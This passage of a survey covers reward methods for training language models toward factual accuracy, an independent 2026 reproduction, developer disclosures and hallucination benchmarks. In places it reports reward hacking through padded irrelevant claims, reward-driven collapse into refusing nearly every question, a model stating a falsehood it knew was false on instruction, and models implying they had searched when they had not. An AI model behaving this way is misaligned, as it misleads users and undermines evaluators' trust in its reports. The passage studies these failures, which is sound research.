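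When an answer has 8 supported claims out of 10, the model can raise its expected score by adding any claim with more than a 73 per cent chance of being judged supported. General facts about a subject easily meet this threshold. If the model adds ten true statements about immigration law, its score rises to 18/21, or 0.86, but the answer still contains the same number of errors.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

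| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The model with the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims had the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model. Its precision rose by 23.1 points, and it made 23 per cent more supported claims.

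Nearly half of that gain came before reinforcement learning. The researchers had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each, which raised precision to 55.9 per cent. Direct preference optimisation then raised it to 67.8 per cent, almost the same as reinforcement learning, but with a win rate of only 37.8 per cent.

Chen and colleagues used VeriScore both to compute the training reward and to score the test results, although different models extracted and checked the claims in each case. They acknowledge that their model may have adapted to the checker's quirks. They did not have people check the answers, partly because of an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

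### Credit for admitting ignorance

For short questions with an answer key, the main choice is how much to reward "I don't know". *TruthRL* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50 per cent.

This matters most when none of the model's answers is right. A right-or-wrong reward then produces no update, but with the three-level reward from *TruthRL*, one "I don't know" alongside three wrong answers gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. In the paper's experiments, the right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstention to almost zero, while the three-level reward preserved it.

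KnowRL gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being correct earns this much on average:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Answering earns more on average than the 1 point for abstaining only if the model's probability of being correct is above two thirds. KnowRL also adds or subtracts a point for format, and adds the share of claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. If the model makes four claims while reasoning about a botanist's birthplace and the knowledge base supports three, it earns another 0.75 points.

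Ren and colleagues report that after training, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer wrong answers on the 300 SimpleQA questions, down from 78.0 to 57.7 per cent, while its refusals rose from 20.3 to 40.7 per cent. These figures imply five correct answers both before and after training, so the model became more truthful but no more accurate. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 40.9 to 36.9 per cent, while its score on a mathematics competition rose from 30.0 to 33.3.

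They also trained versions without parts of the reward. Without the check on reasoning, 60.7 per cent of answers were wrong, only three points more than with it. When they subtracted a point for refusing instead of adding one, 78.7 per cent were wrong. The credit for abstaining therefore accounted for most of the reduction in wrong answers on SimpleQA. On a Chinese version of the test, the model gave fewer wrong answers without the check on reasoning, mainly because it refused more often.

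Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, try to establish what a model knows before training it. They sample six answers to each question. If at least one is correct, they count the model as having the knowledge, and if all six mean the same thing, they count it as "honest", which here means consistent. They write the result into the prompt in words, then use this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a number from −2 to +2 for the knowledge state

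The second part of the published formula depends on the question but not on the answer. It is the same whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or says "I don't know", so it gives no incentive to admit ignorance rather than answer that question wrongly.

With the full FAITH system, Llama 3 8B reached an average precision of 74.3 per cent on three sets of questions, compared with 61.5 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. Precision here means the share of the questions the model "knows" for which it gives the correct answer. Fine-tuning with the knowledge states alone reached 72.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning added 1.5 points, and retrieving Wikipedia passages to correct answers added another 0.5.

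### Rewards for stated confidence

A developer can also ask a model to state its confidence and reward it for being calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

A correct answer with 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is:

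p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that bounded scoring rules of this kind reward both accuracy and calibration, and reports that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration while this reward improved it.

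The correctness term is essential because a reward based on the Brier score alone can favour a false answer over an uncertain one. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses such a reward as a comparison for its own method. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model's stated confidence is well calibrated, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p). A model could therefore get the maximum of 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it, while an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right would get an average of only 0.79. Under the combined reward, the wrong answer gets 0 and the uncertain one averages 0.09.

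The limit on the penalty also matters. If the developer replaced the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, the best expected reward for the 30 per cent answer would be −0.31. The false answer with zero confidence would again be the better choice.

This approach does not require a developer to decide how cautious the model should be. The model always gives its best answer, and the user or another program can ignore answers below a chosen confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward. But the approach needs a single outcome to score, so it works better for a question about the botanist's birthday than for a request to write her biography.

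### Rewarding what the model already knows

Methods that reward precision can make answers shorter, because leaving out a fact is the easiest way to avoid an error. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by finding out which true facts a base model can already state. They sample eight answers to each prompt, check the claims against Wikipedia and put the supported ones on a checklist. Suppose the checklist for the botanist has five facts, and a new answer states three correctly, contradicts one and omits one. The reward includes both the answer's recall, which is 3/5, and its precision on the checklist, which is 3/4.

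A small reward model also scores each claim in the answer, including those outside the checklist, so training needs no web searches. Li and colleagues at Baidu report a better balance between precision and recall than with rewards based on FActScore, which consistently reduced recall. Every fact on the checklist came from the model, so the checklist can't add knowledge, but it rewards the model for using knowledge it already has.

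*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets the model speculate in its reasoning but not in its answer. VeriScore labels each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to remove or soften anything that depends on unreliable steps. The model then learns to write the labels and the revised answer itself. On 1,000 examples, the rewriting alone raised average precision from 67.8 to 79.8 per cent.

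This changes the training data rather than the reward, but Luo and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on VeriScore. The table gives average F1 scores on five benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Reinforcement learning on VeriScore | Fine-tuning on labelled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
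| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

A factuality reward helped the Llama model considerably and the largest Qwen model slightly, but did not help the other two. Some of the advantage of the labelled reasoning may come from GPT-5's editing. VeriScore was again used for both the labels and the test scores.

### The 2026 reproduction

All these results come from the teams that designed the methods, and each team used different models, data and tests. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the method of Chen and colleagues. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, as far as they could, but none of the five methods reproduced in full.

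- **FLAME:** With Llama 2 70B, precision on biographies was 54.2 per cent, compared with 51.6 for the ordinary pipeline. Ordinary preference tuning lowered precision by 2.3 points, close to the published 2.4, which supports FLAME's diagnosis. But a judge preferred FLAME's answers only 37.7 per cent of the time, so the claim that it costs no helpfulness did not hold. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute the unreleased reward models and use a newer judge.
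- **FactAlign:** The released model scored 2.7 points of F1 higher than the model it started from, with 19 per cent fewer unsupported claims. When Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma 2B themselves, its score fell by 2.6 points. They had left out the general preference data that FactAlign mixes in, and they conclude that the gain depends on it.
- **KnowRL:** The released model's reported score on SimpleQA rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, slightly more than in the original results. That score ignores refusals, which rose from 10 to 93 per cent. Out of 500 questions, the model answered nine correctly before training and two after it.
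- **Chen and colleagues:** Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on other prompts, compared with published gains of about 21 and 20 points. The run used about a tenth of the original training steps, so it says little about the full method.
- **FAITH:** Reinforcement learning added 0.3 points to precision on average, compared with a published 1.2, and the model almost never refused to answer. Amatya and colleagues omitted the retrieval stage because they lacked its training data.

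Four of their training runs for KnowRL also ended with the model refusing nearly every question. The reward encourages refusal because a model that is right 2 per cent of the time receives an average of −0.94 for answering and 1 for refusing. A run with KnowRL's full procedure and published settings avoided this collapse, so the reward does not make it inevitable.

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave the resulting models the same tests. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions. VeriScore checked long answers to 495 requests for biographies and 253 other factual prompts. The table gives percentages for the original model and the five trained versions. The last column is the F1 score after a language model removed claims irrelevant to the prompt.

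| Method | TruthfulQA, correct | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, declined | Biographies, precision | Biographies, relevant F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.6 | 3.4 | 81.2 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 3.2 | 85.1 | 33.8 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 3.2 | 81.3 | 34.3 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 3.2 | 82.2 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 23.1 | 5.2 | 41.4 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
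| FAITH | 17.0 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 37.4 | 3.6 |

No method did substantially better than the original model. FAITH and the method of Chen and colleagues made gains on SimpleQA, but they also made far more errors. The original model answered about 15 per cent of the questions wrongly, compared with 53 per cent for Chen and colleagues' method and 95 per cent for FAITH.

FAITH's high precision on biographies comes from answers that are about three words long and contain an average of 0.4 supported claims. The only other statistically significant improvement was a 1.7-point gain in relevant F1 for Chen and colleagues' method, and it disappeared when Amatya and colleagues raised K, the expected number of claims, from 20 to 23.

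The large drops on TruthfulQA have little to do with the factuality rewards. When Amatya and colleagues tested the models after supervised fine-tuning, before the rewards had any effect, scores had already fallen to 23.6 per cent for the method of Chen and colleagues and 16.5 per cent for FAITH. FAITH's fine-tuning data consists of very short answers, while Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on long reasoning followed by long answers. Both datasets changed how the model responded, and later training barely changed accuracy on short questions.

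### How far the null result reaches

The reproduction is good evidence that these methods do not reliably transfer to a new setting with modest resources, but weaker evidence that factuality rewards do not work. Amatya and colleagues used one small model, trained each version once, and adjusted a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. They also trained for less time than the original projects. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found a gain of more than six points from a VeriScore reward on a model from the same Llama family, after first fine-tuning it to reason.

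The common test also departed from FLAME's main principle, which is to fine-tune a model on its own answers to factual prompts. Amatya and colleagues instead reused answers from Llama 2 70B, so the smaller Llama-3.1 model may have been trained on facts that were new to it, the problem FLAME is meant to avoid.

Amatya and colleagues contacted the teams behind all five methods about differences between the papers and the released code. By the time they wrote their report, only the FAITH team had replied. It supplied the missing data for the retrieval stage and confirmed that it had lost one of that stage's configuration files.

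### Errors in the checker

Part of the difficulty is measuring accuracy consistently. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's claim extraction twice on the same answers, fewer than half of the answers yielded the same list of claims both times. Replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA.

Changing the evidence had a larger effect than changing the method. When the checker used each person's Wikipedia article instead of a web search, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. The switch also changed the ranking by precision, moving the method of Chen and colleagues from slightly below the original model to significantly above it.

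About two fifths of the biographies from models that wrote at length contained true but irrelevant claims. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The precision term of the reward from Chen and colleagues gave this answer 0.93.

Amatya and colleagues regard such answers as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. The reward would encourage these answers, but the original model also wrote irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 6.8 points for the original model and 4.1 points for the model trained on the reward. On the other factual prompts, it lowered precision by 12.7 points for the original model and 15.3 points for the trained one. Chen and colleagues' experiments provide clearer evidence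 of hacking, because precision rose as the win rate fell.

Two of the reproduction's authors tested VeriScore by independently labelling 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 78 per cent of the claims, and where they agreed, VeriScore's label matched theirs 84 per cent of the time. They confirmed 97 per cent of the claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65 per cent of its rejections, so about a third of the rejected claims in the sample had support that VeriScore had missed. A reward based on these labels would sometimes penalise a model for a well-supported statement.

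The relevance filter had a similar bias. It correctly classified 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed, so the figures above probably overstate how much of the text was irrelevant. The sample contained equal shares of each combination of labels, so these rates do not apply directly to a typical answer.

### Evidence and truth

The two annotators judged whether the retrieved evidence supported a claim and were instructed not to use their own knowledge, so even their labels measured agreement with the evidence. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly distinguishes truthfulness from agreement with trusted publishers, because even trusted publishers make mistakes.

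A reward from a claim-level checker is still closer to accuracy than a reward for approval, because new evidence can change it without new comparisons from raters. But the evidence changes the reward only if the search finds it and the checker accepts it. If the search misses the botanist's birth certificate and returns only web pages with the wrong birthday, the checker will label the true date "not supported", and training will make the model less likely to state it.

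## What developers report about the models they release

The methods that Amatya and colleagues tested come from research papers. A company that sells a chatbot may use similar methods, and outsiders learn about them mainly from what the company publishes at release. A closed model, whose parameters the company keeps private, usually comes with a system card that covers safety tests and capabilities. An open model, whose parameters anyone can download, usually comes with a technical report that gives more detail about training.

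A developer's statement that a model makes fewer factual errors than the last one only reports a test result. It doesn't show that any stage of training was aimed at facts, because a larger model, newer text or longer reasoning could produce the same result. A statement such as "we trained the model to cite its sources" does describe training. If a system card doesn't mention such training, that isn't evidence either way, because system cards leave out most details of training.

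### Closed models

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said that reducing factual hallucinations was one focus of training. It trained the models to browse effectively for current information and to hallucinate less when they rely on stored knowledge. OpenAI did not say whether it did this by changing a reward, a dataset or the instructions for raters.

That statement does not extend to later models. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-5.5. The company said it trained the model on a mixture of public, licensed and user-supplied data, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. The article adds that GPT-5.5 was more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently.

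In a short section on data and training, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data filtering and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to refine its thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. These skills could help a model catch a false statement, but the section does not mention factual accuracy. In a later section, OpenAI says that it teaches the model to understand the Model Spec with a large and varied set of examples. Since the Model Spec covers factual errors and uncertainty, some of these examples probably concern accuracy. OpenAI does not say how many do, or whether anyone compared the answers with sources.

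For the card's section on hallucinations, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, then measured how often each model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The gap was largest at the settings with the least reasoning, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain all of it.

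The choice of conversations may favour Astra, the newer model. If users flagged some of them because Sol had made a mistake, the test includes questions on which Sol was known to be weak. No conversations could have been flagged for Astra's mistakes, because nobody had used it yet. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, but this selection could also exaggerate the difference between the models.

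Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same parameters but have different safeguards. Anthropic says it cleaned the pretraining data by removing duplicates and applying classifiers, but not whether any classifier judged accuracy. It describes post-training as "aimed at making it an assistant whose behavior aligns with the values" in Claude's constitution, and it pays crowdworkers to choose between answers, among other tasks. Those values include honesty, good calibration and attention to evidence, so the stated aim includes truthfulness. However, the card's account of training does not describe a reward based on factual accuracy.

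Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 also show how properties related to truth can change in different directions between two models:

- **Factual recall:** without search, it gave both more correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5, because it abstained less often.
- **Faithfulness:** in automated conversations, it was less likely than earlier models to misreport the contents of a file or what a user had said.
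- **Honesty:** on the MASK benchmark, it contradicted its own beliefs more often than other recent Claude models. When a developer's instructions called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was faked, even after noting in its reasoning that this was false. It went along partly because it judged the request to be low in harm.

Training on many tasks and principles could explain this pattern more easily than training on a single measure of truth, since each task or principle may affect a different property. Anthropic also reports that hallucination "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but this is again a test result and does not show the cause.

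### Open models

Technical reports for open models more often describe the rewards and data. Several reports from 2025 mention factual accuracy, but newer models have replaced the ones they describe, and developers may have changed their methods.

Moonshot AI aimed at factual accuracy in two stages of training Kimi K2. One was pretraining, for which it had a model reword passages of knowledge-rich text in different styles and checked that each new version agreed with the original. An early version of Kimi K2 scored about 24 per cent on SimpleQA after training on the original text ten times, and about 29 per cent after training once on each of ten rewordings. The loss was still cross-entropy. Rewording gives the model more ways to learn a fact, but it would reinforce an error in the source just as well.

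Moonshot AI also trained a judge to find sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the text available to the model, and used its verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. This rewards faithfulness to that text, so the judge may accept an error copied from a retrieved article.

DeepSeek described how it trained DeepSeek-V3.2 to search. It picked obscure subjects from web text. One AI agent explored each subject with search tools and wrote a question with an answer, and other agents tried to answer the question. Another agent checked all the answers through search, and DeepSeek kept a question only if the intended answer was correct and the other agents' answers were wrong. For other requests that benefit from search, a reward model graded answers against written criteria. DeepSeek said the combination was meant to improve both factual reliability and helpfulness.

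This procedure selects questions that models make mistakes on and whose answers can be confirmed by search. Rewarding a model for matching those answers is aimed at accuracy, within the limits of what the checking agent found. However, the reward mainly teaches the model to find answers, and may not make it better at recalling them.

Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes a reward system for more than 20 kinds of task. For some of them, another model compared Qwen3's answer with a reference answer. For tasks where Qwen3 received retrieved documents, Alibaba added rewards for answers that were accurate and consistent with the documents, which the report says was meant to reduce hallucination.

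Z.ai, like OpenAI with InstructGPT, used human raters' judgements to train for factual accuracy. The report on its GLM-4.5 model says that annotators compared answers on several qualities, including instruction-following, safety and factual correctness, and that Z.ai trained a reward model on their choices.

Ai2's published recipe for Olmo 3 has no separate category for factual recall. Ai2 also releases the training data, so outsiders can search it for examples of factual recall, which they can't do with closed models.

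The table compares these accounts. The last column lists questions that the developer's description of training does not settle.

| Model | Date | Stage | Signal used | Where the aim sits | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | A stated focus on fewer hallucinations | Which data or rewards served it |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Training on the Model Spec; reinforcement learning | Examples of how to apply the Model Spec | Written principles | Whether any reward checked facts |
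| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Post-training | Agreement with the constitution; crowdworkers' preferences | Written principles | Whether any reward checked facts |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Pretraining; reinforcement learning | Reworded reference text; a faithfulness judge | Data and reward | How much weight the judge had |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Answers confirmed by search; written grading criteria | Data and reward | Effect on answers without search |
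| Qwen3 | May 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Reference answers; agreement with retrieved documents | Reward | Share of factual questions |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | Preference tuning | Human comparisons | Instructions to raters | How raters checked facts |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code, instruction-following and graded chat | No separate aim at factual recall | Effect of the graded chat on accuracy |

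Developers have therefore trained at least some production models for factual accuracy. Several of the disclosed signals concern documents that a model receives or finds while answering. Only Moonshot AI's reworded text is clearly meant to help a model remember more facts.

### Measuring hallucination without search

Test results may show something about training that developers don't disclose. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is useful for this because it separates what a model knows from how it behaves when it doesn't know. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, based on academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer from memory, without web search.

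The benchmark reports three main figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the remaining questions:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100. This amounts to deducting 1 point for each error, which sets the confidence threshold at 50 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2025) penalises errors for the same reason as Kalai and colleagues, to avoid rewarding guesses.

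If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent, and its net score is 50. Readers can easily mistake the hallucination rate for the share of the model's answers that are false, which is 10/70, or about 14 per cent.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the same model learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it will have 80 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Its hallucination rate doubles to 50 per cent, although it makes no more errors than before. A model can lower its rate to zero by declining every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, at 44.

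Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gave these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
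| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Since its net score was 46, it must have answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59 per cent correctly and only about 5 per cent wrongly. Fable 5.1 therefore got more answers right, whether from knowledge or guesswork, while Carbon left many more questions unanswered.

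Whether Fable 5.1 or Carbon did better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is L points, Fable 5.1 scores about 68 − 22L and Carbon about 59 − 5L, so Fable 5.1 leads only when L is below roughly 0.5.

Scores from different testers are also hard to compare. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 on the benchmark's public questions, equivalent to 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Fable 5.1 has the same parameters, but Artificial Analysis gave it 46. One reason may be that Fable's safeguards route some sensitive requests to a less capable model. The two companies also used different sets of questions and may have used different settings.

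### Whether the scores point to post-training

Two models with similar accuracy but very different hallucination rates presumably contain similar amounts of knowledge and differ in when they answer. In March 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracies of 56 and 55 per cent on the original version of the benchmark, but net scores of 16 and 33. The other figures in this table follow from those numbers and are approximate.

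| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |

For every 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers than the older model and only one fewer correct answer. If the only change were that it declined to answer more often, about 18 of the 19 answers it withheld would have been wrong, which would require it to detect its own mistakes almost perfectly. It probably withheld some correct answers too, and made up for them by learning or working out others.

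A change in post-training would be a natural explanation, since experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Gekhman and colleagues produced this kind of shift through fine-tuning alone. The two small OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared are also consistent with this explanation. When the same formula is applied to their SimpleQA results, o4-mini has a hallucination rate of about 99 per cent and GPT-5-thinking-mini a rate of about 33 per cent, with nearly equal accuracy. An effect of training is more plausible in their case because OpenAI had said that it trained GPT-5 to hallucinate less.

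General ability doesn't explain the differences well. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a broad index of capabilities in 2025 but poorly on AA-Omniscience, because they hallucinated often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that usually ranked below them, did well on AA-Omniscience. Fine-tuning for its model family included refusals for questions that the model consistently got wrong, which should produce a result like this.

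However, Llama 3.1 405B is also much larger than gpt-oss-120b, and larger models can store more facts. Its net score could be high for that reason rather than because it was trained to abstain. Results from one model can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare two versions of Llama, one fine-tuned with the refusals and one without.

More recent results also show that the most knowledgeable model is not necessarily the best at declining to answer when it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from April 2026 ranked GPT-5.5 highest for accuracy, at 57 per cent, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 per cent.

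Causes other than a deliberate aim at accuracy could produce such differences:

- **Caution about safety.** A model trained to refuse risky medical or legal requests may also decline harmless questions in those fields. The benchmark would count this as an abstention even if the model knew the answer.
- **Different instructions.** A model that follows instructions closely may abstain more when a prompt invites it to. This could come from general training in following instructions, with no examples about facts.
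- **Better calibration from pretraining.** A model can abstain on the right questions only if something in its parameters distinguishes them. A change in pretraining could strengthen that signal, even if post-training stayed the same.
- **Imitation of another model.** A developer that fine-tunes on a cautious model's answers may copy its caution without intending to.
- **Grading.** A partly correct answer does not count as a hallucination. A model that gives vague or incomplete answers could therefore have a lower rate than one that commits itself.

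Developers may also train for the benchmark itself, or choose among versions of a model by its score. Results from Artificial Analysis provide some evidence against simple memorisation of the public questions. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and a mean difference of only 0.2 points. If a few developers had trained on the public answers, their models should have done noticeably better on those questions than on the private ones. The comparison cannot detect training on similar questions, or training to abstain whenever a question looks like part of a quiz, because either would raise both scores.

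Together with the experiments in which researchers changed only the fine-tuning, the scores are therefore good evidence that post-training affects how often a model guesses. They cannot show whether Google changed a factuality reward, the data, the balance of refusals or several things at once between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

### Looking things up

AA-Omniscience measures only what a model can recall from its parameters. Chatbots can also search the web while answering, which lets them use facts they never learned or that changed after training. A user who asks for the botanist's birthday sees a correct answer either way, but recall and search depend on different kinds of training.

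OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, is an early example of training a model to search. OpenAI recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-only browser, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to copy their actions, such as entering a search, following a link and quoting a passage. Raters then compared pairs of answers, each shown with its citations, and OpenAI trained a reward model on roughly 21,500 comparisons. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

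Raters preferred this system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time. On TruthfulQA, about 75 per cent of its answers were truthful, and about 54 per cent were both truthful and informative. The figures for the best model in the original TruthfulQA study, which had no search, were 58 and 21 per cent. The reward was still a prediction of raters' choices, but OpenAI aimed for accuracy by telling raters to judge whether the cited sources supported the answer.

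WebGPT's developers warned that a capable model could learn to pick the sources that raters would find most convincing, even if those sources did not fairly represent the evidence. Raters who looked only at the cited passages could not tell what the model had left out.

Verifiable rewards avoid part of this problem because they depend on whether the final answer is correct. In a system like DeepSeek's, a search earns a reward only if it leads to the confirmed answer, however persuasive its sources are. The model can learn to rephrase a failed query, open a second page or compare two dates, as long as these habits lead to more correct answers. But the reward doesn't directly train the model to cite sources accurately.

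To separate the effect of training from the effect of search, a tester would need a model's accuracy with and without search, both before and after the training. Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of questions correctly without search and 60 per cent with it. After it is trained to search, the figures are 42 and 80 per cent. Training added only 2 points without search but 20 points with it, so most of the gain from training came from using the search engine better. If a developer reported only the change from 40 to 80 per cent, readers could not tell that the model would have gained 20 of those points from access to search before the training.

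System cards seldom include all four figures. For example, OpenAI published a comparison of factual errors in GPT-5's thinking version and o3 on ChatGPT-style prompts with browsing switched on. GPT-5's error rate was 65 per cent lower, which could reflect better searching, better recall or more frequent expressions of doubt.

HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, compares the same model with and without search. It has 950 starting questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with follow-up questions. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge searches for the sources, reads them in full where it can, and checks whether they support what the model wrote.

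Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best result but still erred in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent without search. The parameters were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from access to the web and the model's ability to use it. The figures predate Opus 5.5 and the other models that now lead AA-Omniscience, so they are weak evidence of the lowest error rate that current systems can achieve.

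Search reduces invented citations more than it reduces claims that the cited source doesn't support. A model without search often has to cite from memory and may invent a court case, while a model with search can copy the details of a real one from a results page. HalluHard found that even with search, models still commonly cited real sources that did not support their claims. A user who follows a link and finds a real judgment may trust the claim without reading the judgment.

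HalluHard measures agreement with sources, so it counts an unsupported claim as an error even if the claim is true. This suits its purpose because a lawyer or doctor needs to be able to check the answer. A reward based on such a judge would therefore train for verifiable citations first and accuracy second, much as VeriScore does.

Training a model to search also means it can mislead users in a new way, by implying that it searched when it didn't. OpenAI tested for this by giving models tasks that would normally require search while the search tool was unavailable, then checking whether they acknowledged this in their final message. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. An answer from memory could still be correct, but the user would be wrong about where it came from and would have less reason to check it.
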